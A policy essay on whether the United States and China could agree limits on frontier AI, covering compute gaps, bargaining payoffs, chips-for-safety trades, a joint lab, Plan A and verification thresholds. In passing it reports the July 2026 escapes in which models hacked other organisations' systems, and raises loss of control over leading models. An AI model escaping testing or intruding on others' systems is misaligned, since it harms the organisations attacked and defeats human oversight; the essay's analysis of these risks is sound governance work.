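The gap may now be growing. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November), Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

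Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists those scores as 1,503 for the best American model in March 2026 and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. The percentage makes the gap look tiny, but it means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual interpretation of such scores, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The votes are also weak evidence of ability in hacking or scientific research, where a lead would matter most to a government.

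Measuring the gap in months also has problems. As scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, new models arrive in jumps. A Chinese model therefore often falls between two American ones, and the gap looks longer or shorter depending on which one a researcher picks. The measure also shows only how long ago American models were at China's present level. China could take more or less time than that to reach the present American level.

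The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same research, says the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

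China has so few chips that its models should be further behind than they are. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, which by itself would put China 13 months behind. Distillation closes about half of that gap, so by this estimate it helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

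China leads in much of the physical economy. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports from the Stanford index that China installs more industrial robots than any other country and produces more AI patents and publications. It also makes more batteries, solar panels and electric cars. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan) reports that China added more than eight times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. For now, China lacks the chips to turn its spare electricity into frontier AI.

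Chinese models are often cheaper too. When Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same online coffee shop, most produced a site that worked. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). A budget model from OpenAI was cheaper than both, at $4.35.

How much each lead matters depends on how the gains from AI arrive. If superintelligence arrives within a few years and its first owner can dictate terms, models and compute are nearly all that matters. If the gains come gradually, as factories, hospitals and armies adopt AI, China's robots and power stations matter much more.

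### Why a leader might refuse

Equal limits would constrain the United States more than China. Suppose the two agreed that nobody would train a model with more compute than the largest Chinese company could gather. China would give up nothing at first, while American companies would have to leave chips unused. Limits proportional to what each side has now would preserve the American lead, so China would probably refuse them.

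The United States would give up less if the limit covered only the training of the largest models. Heim argued in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that America's advantage in total compute would still matter after Chinese models had caught up. The country with more chips can run more copies of a model and use them in more of its economy. A limit on training would not reduce this advantage.

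A leader may also expect its lead to grow. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would gain from this policy. In the worked example, if the leader's chance of winning rose from 70% to 90%, the smallest share it would accept would go from 64 to about 77 of the 120, so a leader that expects such a rise has little reason to sign for 64 now.

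Inspections could also expose American secrets. Part of the American lead is knowledge of how to train models well, and inspectors who watched an American company at work could learn things that Chinese companies now have to work out for themselves. American officials already think China is taking too much. On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "malicious" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. American inspectors in China would probably learn less, because American companies are ahead and the best Chinese models are mostly public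 already.

China might also cheat. If American companies stopped while Chinese ones secretly kept working at their usual pace, the American lead would be gone in roughly six months. The United States could then restart with far more chips and perhaps recover, but six months of undetected work might be enough for China if being first was decisive.

Some deals would create new dangers. Under a proposal called Plan A, the United States and China could each disable the other's AI computing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the proposal, argues that leaders would be swapping a diffuse and uncertain risk for a definite one. They would know exactly what their rival could do to them, and the rival might do it for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

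A president who signed a deal would also face attacks at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A president who accepted limits on American companies would be an easier target than a senator who had only taken part in a panel, and could not show voters the disaster the limits had prevented.

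### Why a leader might accept

The lead could disappear anyway. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it ranked third in the world on one widely used comparison. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, as American companies released newer models. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told The Korea Times that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had argued in July that even if American companies pulled ahead again, China had shown it could catch up quickly.

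If the lead is going to shrink, the leader will get better terms by bargaining early. In the worked example, a leader with a 70% chance of winning can get between 64 and about 83 of the 120, because the trailing state would rather race than concede more. Once the two are level, the range falls to between about 51 and 69. The United States lost an advantage by waiting when it led in missiles with multiple warheads and declined to limit them, and the Soviet Union then built its own.

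Winning also doesn't protect a country from its own AI, and the country in front will usually be the first to build systems that nobody yet knows how to control. The escapes of 2026 support this, since the models that hacked into other organisations' systems in July belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies. Even if the leader in the example were certain to win, its fallback would be worth only 80, because a fifth of races end in catastrophe. It would gain from any deal that gave it more than about 84 of the 120, and the trailing state, certain to lose, would settle for about 17. That leaves the same 19 to bargain over as before.

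The best reply is that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. The Washington Post reported that a lead in hacking skills gives governments and businesses time to strengthen their defences before attackers everywhere have similar tools. The United States used some of this time in the spring, when the Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair weaknesses in their software after Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious ones in widely used programs. A deal that ended the lead would give up this benefit. But the extra time helps protect against people who misuse AI later, and does little about a leading model that escapes while its makers are testing it.

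### If the United States were behind

China could overtake the United States in frontier AI if it learned to make better chips, or if progress came to depend less on compute. The United States would then have more to gain than China from a deal on equal terms. But it would also have new reasons to hesitate, most of all the hope of catching up.

In the worked example, the trailing state has a 30% chance of winning the race. The table shows how the terms it will accept change if that chance improves.

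| Trailing state's chance of winning | Fallback | Smallest acceptable share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.2 | about 37 |
| 45% | 44.8 | about 47 |
| 60% | 54.4 | about 57 |

Suppose its rival offers a share of 50, which is worth 47.5 after allowing for the 5% risk of catastrophe that remains under the deal. The state would reject this if it put its chance above about 49%, so the offer is generous at 30% but too low at 60%.

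A deal is still possible after the odds change, provided both sides agree that they have changed. The former leader would now have a 40% chance and would accept about 44, leaving 19 to divide, just as before. But if it still thought it had a 70% chance, it would want 64, and the two sides together would want about 121, slightly more than there is to share.

This kind of disagreement is most likely when one side is about to catch up, because the evidence is usually secret. An American laboratory that had found a much better way to train models could not prove it to Beijing without giving the method away. American negotiators would hold out for more, and Beijing might think they were bluffing. JPMorganChase's report *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that neither the governments nor the companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or their constraints. The true position tends to emerge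 only through events such as the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025.

If the United States were behind, it might also fear being locked into second place. A limit on new models would hold it back as it was catching up, while its rival kept whatever it had built before signing. The exchange in Stafford and Trager's model would go further and guarantee the leader's victory, and it is hard to imagine an American president defending that in public.

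Bargaining from behind would also be unpleasant because the United States would have less to offer. Access to advanced chips is the most obvious thing Washington can offer Beijing in a deal on AI. If China had overtaken the United States, it would probably be because it no longer needed those chips so badly, so the offer would be worth much less. This is a stronger reason to make a deal before falling behind than to refuse one afterwards, because by then the United States would also be worse off without a deal.

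The United States already trails in some fields, which complicates its position as leader in AI. Chan told Congress that China's national programmes aim to integrate AI into manufacturing, healthcare and government services. A deal that slowed only frontier models would hold back the field where the United States is strongest and leave those programmes largely unaffected. Even with a six-month lead in models, that could seem a bad trade to an American official who expects AI's value to come mainly from factories and robots.

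### Would there be a deal if China led?

Bessent told CNBC during the Beijing summit in May 2026 that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. He did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

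Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, expects the side that is falling behind to want a deal more. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* had questioned whether China would think it needed one. In reply, Kokotajlo conceded that if China caught up, the plan's argument for why China would agree would be much weaker, but he thought the United States would then be more likely to want a deal.

Both can be right, because Kokotajlo was predicting how much each side would want a deal, while Bessent was predicting whether there would be talks, which require both governments to be willing. If China led, the United States might be eager for talks and China might not agree to them. Bessent also thought that China had come to talks because it was behind, which relies on Kokotajlo's idea.

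Bessent said the United States, as the leader, was willing to talk because it would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". That is a good reason for a leader to discuss standards, but China could have the same reason if it were ahead. His prediction therefore needs a further assumption, perhaps that a leading China would be less interested than the United States in writing rules for others, or that Washington would refuse to discuss rules that somebody else had written.

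The models give no general reason to think a deal requires an American lead. In the worked example, if the two sides agree on the odds, the gain from a deal is the same whoever is ahead, and a change of leader alters only how they divide it. The size of the gap may matter more. Stafford and Trager found cases in which a leader too far ahead saw no need for a deal. A gap of about six months in either direction may leave the leader worried enough to bargain, though nobody knows how to convert months into the steps of their model.

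### How the choice looks from Beijing

China is now in the position the United States would be in if it fell behind, so on Kokotajlo's reasoning it should be more eager for a deal. It has some reason to want one, because the Communist Party could lose its hold on power if a rogue AI caused chaos across the country. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, suggests that Chinese leaders think their own laboratories are under control and worry more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, China would gain from American restraint even without winning the AI race.

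But Chinese leaders may not expect to fall behind. In October the state newspaper China Daily ran *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. The critique of Plan A argues that a rising and confident country is unlikely to accept an extremely intrusive deal to prevent a defeat it does not expect. China could point to its position in batteries, robots and electricity, and to how quickly its companies have caught up before. Epoch's forecasts for Huawei suggest that this confidence may be misplaced, at least on chips. Even if it is, a government that expects to draw level will want to sign later.

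China could also fear being stuck in second place. If a deal limited new models while American export controls stayed in force, it would look to Beijing like a second way of holding China back. Shortly before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions. The Americans would have to distinguish genuine security threats from "merely technological competition" and prove that any rules were equally effective against their own companies, among which CCTV singled out Anthropic. The Center for American Progress thought the Americans had already mostly met the second condition, since state officials were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier AI from 2028.

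China's official plans also fit the view that Beijing is not racing to superintelligence. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work), and the government has made no concerted move to centralise its compute. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. A government that sees AI this way would have little reason to make concessions for a truce.

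### Washington in 2026

The Trump administration has so far refused to slow American AI development in exchange for Chinese restraint. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this is the reasoning of a player in a stag hunt, who races only because he expects the other player to. The Center for American Progress noted that Chinese cooperation might therefore change Bessent's mind, but thought the American position might also stay the same.

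Other policies do not fit a race in which every month matters. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", yet he pushed to loosen the limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. His definition of winning helps explain this. According to Transformer, he wanted the world to run on American technology, and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Officials who think this way can treat chip sales as a victory. They also see little danger that a deal could remove, so slowing down would look to them like losing customers without gaining any safety.

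The administration has been willing to delay American companies when it could set the terms. According to the Center for American Progress, it kept two of Anthropic's most capable models off the market for weeks by applying export controls to them, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of another model. These delays were temporary, and the administration could end them at any time. A promise to Beijing would take away some of that freedom, which may be much of why officials dislike the idea.

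Senators are divided, though not neatly by party. After the Beijing summit, Semafor asked several of them about the planned talks. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported the administration and wanted "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey and a former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Semafor had asked only about talks between officials, and a deal that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would surely face more resistance.

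AI companies and their staff have pushed in the other direction. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading companies warned in an open letter that AI could soon outpace anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning using AI to build better AI. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing as soon as possible, and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow development when necessary. El Financiero reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had also backed some kind of slowdown.

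Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adopted a formal pause in response, and the letter did not say how pacing would work. Both companies had paused some training after the July incidents, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The word "lawful" in Anthropic's statement points to one obstacle, since American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The companies would probably need government permission to slow down together even if China were not involved.

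The industry has also helped to make a deal politically difficult. When the administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a fund that raised over $100 million for political campaigns, in part to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A candidate who supported slowing down with China might therefore face advertisements paid for by Brockman, even though OpenAI had asked for coordinated pacing.

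Still, the companies' statements would help a president who wanted a deal, because he could tell critics that the businesses with the most to lose from a slower pace had asked for one. That would not answer Blumenthal's objection that China cannot be trusted.

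## What each government could offer the other

A government can still trade with a rival it distrusts if it starts with things it could lose without much harm. Methods for testing AI models are an obvious first choice. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, Singer (2026) suggested that the American and Chinese governments compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. Each side would withhold the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from models, and any specialist knowledge of biology it has fed into them. American companies would advise officials on what was safe to share.

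Both countries would gain, because neither yet knows how to test models well. There are few common standards, and after a model's release its developer may update it or users may discover new abilities in it. China also has more to trade than it had in Geneva in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has since written its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's.

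However, this exchange doesn't restrain either government, since each can learn a better test and ignore the result. Sharing incident reports is also riskier than sharing test methods because the rival learns which safeguard failed, so each government will be tempted to report only what the other would have found out anyway.

Joint action against criminals and terrorists would require more. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage and Werner gave the example of somebody who adapts a language model to biochemistry, uses the model to invent a pathogen and releases it. Such an attack would threaten both countries, and it gets easier as more people learn to copy advanced models. They suggested borrowing ideas from the Frontier Model Forum, through which AI companies work together on safety. The two governments could warn each other about particular groups, or fix weaknesses in software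 that both countries use.

But each government also has its own hackers, so an American agency that explained how it had caught a criminal gang would help Chinese intelligence avoid the gang's mistakes.

The most useful thing China could offer here is to have its companies withhold any model above an agreed level of skill in hacking or biology. A criminal who downloads an open Chinese model can remove its training to refuse dangerous requests, so withholding the most capable models would make American banks and hospitals safer. But Chinese companies rely on open releases to win users abroad, so Beijing would probably want something substantial in return.

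### Chips for safety

Beijing has wanted advanced AI chips since Geneva. In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its limits on selling them to China, and China would commit to stronger safety measures.

Singer wrote that any such deal "ought to be rejected in 2026, just as it was rejected in 2024". He gave little argument for this, but the rest of his article suggests one. In Geneva the Chinese side mainly wanted the export controls lifted, but Singer thinks that people in China have since come to take extreme risks seriously for reasons of their own. If so, the United States would be making concessions in exchange for precautions that China already has reason to take, and China would learn to delay precautions until it was offered something in return.

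Chips would also be a large concession for the United States. The Institute for Progress's estimate of the value of compute implies that each doubling of China's supply would cut about three months from an American lead of perhaps half a year. China could also abandon a testing programme in a week and keep using the chips it had already received for years.

The worked example shows that the trade can leave a leader worse off. Suppose that giving up the chips lowers its chance of winning from 70% to 60%, and that any catastrophe comes from the winner's own AI. Even if China's commitments made Chinese AI perfectly safe, the leader's expected payoff would be 56, compared with 60.8 if it had kept its chips. The trade benefits the leader only if giving up the chips reduces its chance of winning by less than about two percentage points. The leader gains so little because most of the danger it faces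 comes from its own laboratories, which China's commitments don't make safer.

That calculation leaves out the harm criminals could do with Chinese models, whoever wins the race. The best argument for the exchange starts with that harm. The United States could ask for something more specific than "safety", such as limits on releasing dangerous models or a full list of where China's AI chips are. Americans would benefit from either even if they were sure of staying ahead.

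The offer will also lose value with time. Brundage and Werner argued that export controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI, because the United States cannot keep China short of compute indefinitely. They did not propose trading chips for safety, but their argument implies that the United States should make such a trade while China still wants the chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the United States has already loosened its controls repeatedly, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. Neither government has announced a Chinese safety commitment in return.

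People also disagree about whether the controls themselves help or hinder talks. Anthropic, which wants them tightened, claims that a longer American lead would strengthen efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the controls had probably made cooperation less likely. His main reason was smuggling. If Chinese buyers have to obtain chips secretly, even the Chinese government may not know where they are, so it could not prove to Washington that it was keeping a deal. Kokotajlo's argument is more convincing, at least for deals that depend on counting chips. It supports better enforcement and legal sales equally, and he would accept either.

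Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much it would concede for American chips. On 15 May, as he left Beijing, Trump said that China had not approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. He first said that the subject had not come up at the summit, then that it had and that "something could happen on that". If China really is turning down the H200, offering more of them will gain Washington very little. Washington would have to offer better chips, which would reduce the American lead more than H200s would.

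The United States could lower its risk by selling chips in small batches, each conditional on China having kept its side of the deal so far. Or it could let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres outside China, where the owner can cut off a customer overnight. In November, however, the administration tightened the rules on renting.

Singer's rejection therefore seems right for a deal that trades chips for general promises about safety, but it is much less convincing for a small, reversible sale in return for something American officials can check.

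### Sharing the technology, or the money

Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, which makes AI unusual among the things rivals fight over. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) pointed out that the leading state could end the race at any time by giving its best model to the other side. The trailing state would gain more, though the leader would no longer have to fear an attack by a desperate rival. But the trailing state could never be sure it had received the best model, because the leader might be keeping a better one secret.

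Stafford and Trager's scheme, in which the leading state hands over older technology at a steady rate, partly avoids this problem. The trailing state already knows the technology is out of date, so it only has to judge whether the gap is growing.

A government could instead promise its rival a share of the taxes or profits from AI. If the United States made this promise, China would gain something from an American victory and so have less reason to fear one. But once the United States had won, China would have no way to make it pay. Congress would also have to keep approving large payments to Beijing, which is hard to imagine.

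### Equal limits on training

The United States and China could agree not to train models above a certain size, or not to let AI systems automate AI research. Each would give up a chance to win the AI race in exchange for time to learn how to control the systems it has already built.

Goldstein and Salib consider a deal to stop developing frontier AI a nonstarter. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but frontier AI is useful in medicine, science and business, so a country that stops developing it gives up those benefits as well as a weapon.

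They probably overstate the loss. A limit on new models leaves existing ones in use, and companies have hardly begun to fit those into their work. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would transform the world over 20 years about as much as the internet has.

Fairness is a harder problem, because equal ceilings favour China and proportional ones favour the United States. The AI Futures Project wants the American government to introduce a rule now that splits companies' compute, with 80% for serving customers and 20% for research. If China adopted the same rule, research would slow in both countries. But American companies would still have about seven times as much compute for research as Chinese ones, based on Epoch AI's figures for compute added since 2022.

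### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose that the two governments jointly build the world's best AI laboratory. The governments would merge a leading company from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory that might be called OpenSeek. Both would put their AI investment into it, so that it could hire the best researchers and gather the most compute. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one suited to each country's politics and values.

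The merger is meant to solve the problem of hidden models. As long as the joint laboratory is ahead of everyone else, a government that uses its models knows it is at the frontier. Researchers from both countries would work in the same building, and any ideas they passed to colleagues at home would only help keep the two sides level. Since neither government would fear falling behind, the laboratory could take its time over safety.

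The plan also requires the two countries to split inference compute, the chips that run finished models, roughly equally, because a government with the best model but hardly any chips would still be weak. The equal split is probably the hardest term for Washington to accept. If it applied to all the AI chips each country has, Epoch's figures imply that the United States would have to give up more than two fifths of its stock or wait while China built enough to catch up.

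The merger also would not fully solve the problem it is meant to address. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba would still be competing with OpenSeek, and the two governments would have to outspend or restrain them to keep OpenSeek ahead. Either government could also use what its researchers learned there in a secret national project, which would need only a small improvement to pull ahead. The joint laboratory makes such cheating harder to benefit from, but each side would still want to inspect the other's data centres. If they have to do that anyway, they might do just as well to keep their own companies.

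### Tariffs and rare earths

Governments can also pay for restraint on AI with something unrelated to it. Negotiators call this linkage. It works when each side cares most about a different issue, as in this invented example:

| | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| China limits its AI | +8 | −5 |
| The United States cuts tariffs | −4 | +7 |
| Both together | +4 | +2 |

Each government would lose by taking its step alone, but both would be better off if they took the two steps together. Linking steps in this way could be especially useful for AI because the United States has few other things to offer that do not shorten its lead. American manufacturers would lose some sales if tariffs were lowered, but lower tariffs would not speed up a Chinese training run.

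The two governments have already eased export controls on technology and rare earths in exchange for each other's concessions. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China suspended new controls on rare earth exports for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. Each government controlled exports that the other's factories needed and could restrict them again within weeks.

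Linking AI limits to trade is also risky, because a quarrel over steel could lead the United States to restore its tariffs. China would then lose its 7 but still lose 5 by limiting its AI, so it would have a strong reason to drop the limit. Brundage and Werner warned in April 2025 that the trade war would make talks on AI difficult. Any AI commitment tied to the tariff truce would also come up for renewal when the truce expires in January, regardless of what AI laboratories were doing.

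China could also use the link deliberately. If American officials came to depend on Chinese limits on dangerous models, Beijing could threaten to lift them whenever it wanted a concession on soybeans or Taiwan. Washington could likewise threaten to withhold chips.

The incident channel should be kept separate from any trade bargain, because the two governments will need it most during a crisis, when they are also most likely to cancel trade concessions. This seems possible so far, since the new American chip rules of November did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting three days later and discussing AI. Trade concessions make more sense in exchange for demanding limits that a government would not otherwise accept.

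### The terms of Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a deal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), combines several of these exchanges. It is a year-by-year story running to 2040, in which the American government does what the authors recommend and other governments behave as the authors think they would. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, and the deal delays it by ten years. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post about the proposal, described it as basically an arms control deal, in which both countries regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. 80,000 Hours reported that the authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance.

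The two governments begin by telling each other where their AI chips are. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC help to trace the rest. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, gives the plan's estimate that this would locate about 98.5% of existing chips.

These chips would then go to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. Kokotajlo told a podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, that inspectors might also come from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. In data centres that only serve customers, engineers would limit the connections between chips, which would make training a new model extremely inefficient. Customers' conversations would stay as private as they are now. Nothing in the data centres used for research and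 training would be secret.

Plan A would put new chips under joint control. The few companies that design and make them could ship only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would watch the factories. The United States already restricts who may buy advanced chips, so Alexander presented this as a modest change, but the United States now makes those decisions alone and would have to share them with China.

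Companies would also have to publish their research, including how they design and train their models. The authors expect this "total research transparency" to expose dangerous practices early and to reveal whether a company has secretly trained its chatbot to favour a candidate. They also want other companies to be able to catch up by using the published methods, so that no single company or country monopolises AI. The models themselves would remain closed so that nobody could strip out their safeguards.

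A commenter on *AI 2040: Plan A* feared that open publication would help somebody find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He proposed that American and Chinese researchers instead work in each other's laboratories and keep the results secret from everyone else. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know how to build superintelligence, and either could do so without the other finding out. Under the first commenter's proposal, the United States would share its methods only with China, whereas under Plan A it would share them with every country.

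The last main term is a ceiling on how capable AI may be, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the story, they raise it quickly in the early 2030s, then stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems spend several years working on how to make superintelligence safe. A further term, the threat to destroy data centres built since the deal, is meant to discourage either side from leaving.

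Even with equal AI models, the two countries would not stay equal for long if one economy grew faster. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be nine times what it was at the start. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to zones that all the parties monitor, and countries limit their economic growth to one doubling a year.

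The plan says much less about how the governments would settle disagreements. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi argue and threaten each other by phone until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objected that an agreement should replace such confrontations with rules, and doubted that any procedure would suit both governments. Kokotajlo answered that he would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that the plan would be better than the present situation even without one. He may be right about that, but whoever wins those arguments decides when the ceiling rises and which research is legal, so neither government could tell from the text how much it was giving up.

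### Who gains from it

The paper argues that China would accept an enforced tie mainly because it is losing. In the paper's 2029 scenario, the United States has better models and far more compute, which will widen its lead. China can expect to face an American superintelligence without one of its own, and a tie would be much better than that. China would also share American worries about losing control of AI and about the disruption it causes.

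Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control over AI very seriously yet and think time is on their side. He said they are unlikely to want a deal while they believe both. He expects them to change their minds if there are more incidents like the July attack, or if they realise that the chip shortage will keep them behind.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the plan wins China over by offering American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, both of which Washington would refuse to give. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see them as containment enforced by technology. Better inspections would not make an unacceptable division of the benefits acceptable.

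In reply to the same worry, Kokotajlo said that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, which he called "a serious concession to China" and part of the reason China might agree. In exchange, the deal would lock in some of the American lead in chips. He had no strong opinion on exactly where the balance should lie, and invited anyone who finds the plan too conciliatory to propose a tougher version.

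Like Katzke and Futerman, Kokotajlo thinks that winning an AI race could end American democracy or start a war. He therefore thinks most Americans should want the deal even if they expect humans to keep control of AI.

The lead in compute may be worth more than it sounds, because the country with more chips can run more copies of the same model. Once those copies can do the work of human experts, China would in effect be accepting a permanently smaller workforce than the United States, just as it hopes Huawei will close the gap. That U.S. advantage makes the plan easier to defend in Washington, but Friedman expects Beijing to call it containment.

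Friedman's objection does not rule out a deal. Whenever two sides divide something, terms that please one displease the other, and they often settle anyway. The greater obstacle now is that Chinese leaders seem confident of catching up and American officials seem confident of staying ahead. Changing the terms would not help much until one side became less confident.

Friedman's point about sovereignty is harder to answer. He suggests that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one that foreigners inspect. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as necessary for its security. It objects to having American auditors in its data centres, and an extra million chips would not make up for their presence.

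Other critics have said that America would never agree, or that China never would. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who collected the objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, told both groups to start working out an alternative. He also took it as a good sign that so many of the complaints came in opposite pairs. Those pairs could equally mean that no terms would satisfy both governments.

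### What a middle set of terms might contain

Friedman himself thinks some cooperation is possible, and would start with narrow obligations that each side can reverse. His list includes advance notices, limited access to declared civilian data centres, common tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and relief from export controls that depends on China's conduct. Combined with parts of the other proposals, it suggests a deal much smaller than Plan A:

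- Both governments declare their largest civilian data centres and let inspectors make limited visits.
- Companies in both countries run the same tests for skill in hacking and in making pathogens, and keep back models that score above an agreed level.
- Both countries cap the share of compute that companies may use for research.
- The United States licenses more chips to China in small batches, for use only in declared data centres.
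- A panel with members from other countries hears complaints, and either government can leave after giving notice.

The United States would keep its algorithms and most of its lead. It would also learn where many of China's chips are, and criminals would find it harder to obtain dangerous Chinese models. China would get chips it cannot yet make, and American companies would have to slow down under the same rule as Chinese ones. China would also keep inspectors out of its military sites, which would make the deal easier to sign but leave a large gap in what it covers.

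The number of chips would be the hardest thing to settle. With too few, Beijing would see the cap on research as a way to preserve the American advantage, but with too many, the United States would lose its lead within a year or two. Selling in batches would at least let the governments begin before they agree on the total.

Another commenter on *AI 2040: Plan A* preferred to leave algorithms unrestricted and severely limit the supply of chips, which he thought might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. American companies could then keep their methods secret. But unless China received most of the new chips, the limit would preserve the present imbalance in compute, and it is hard to see why Beijing would agree.

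The United States could start on some of these terms before China agrees to a deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regretted writing a story in which almost nothing important happens until the two countries make a deal. He now thinks the United States would be more likely to get one if it had already imposed a good version of the rules on its own companies. Doing so would also partly meet the condition China's state broadcaster set in September, that any rules must work equally well against American firms.

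## How each side would check the other

A deal can hold even if cheating sometimes succeeds. A government that is thinking of cheating weighs the benefits of complying against the chance of gaining a secret advantage and the risk of being caught. Checking is good enough when cheating looks worse to that government than complying.

Some illustrative values show how good that is. Say that keeping the deal is worth 57 to a state, which was the value of an even split in the worked example. Cheating in secret is worth 80. If the other side finds out, the race resumes and the cheat gets 44, a little less than the 48 that an evenly matched state would expect from racing. If p is the chance of detection, the state complies when:

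57 ≥ (1 − p) × 80 + p × 44

Detection therefore has to be at least 64% likely (23 ÷ 36). A larger prize for cheating raises that figure:

| Value of cheating in secret | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 65 | 38% |
| 80 | 64% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 200 | 92% |

Checks should be stricter for rules that a party could gain more by breaking. A company that skimps on safety tests gains a few weeks, and occasional inspections may be enough to deter that. A state that secretly built the first superintelligence might gain nearly everything, so a two-in-three chance of detection would probably not deter it.

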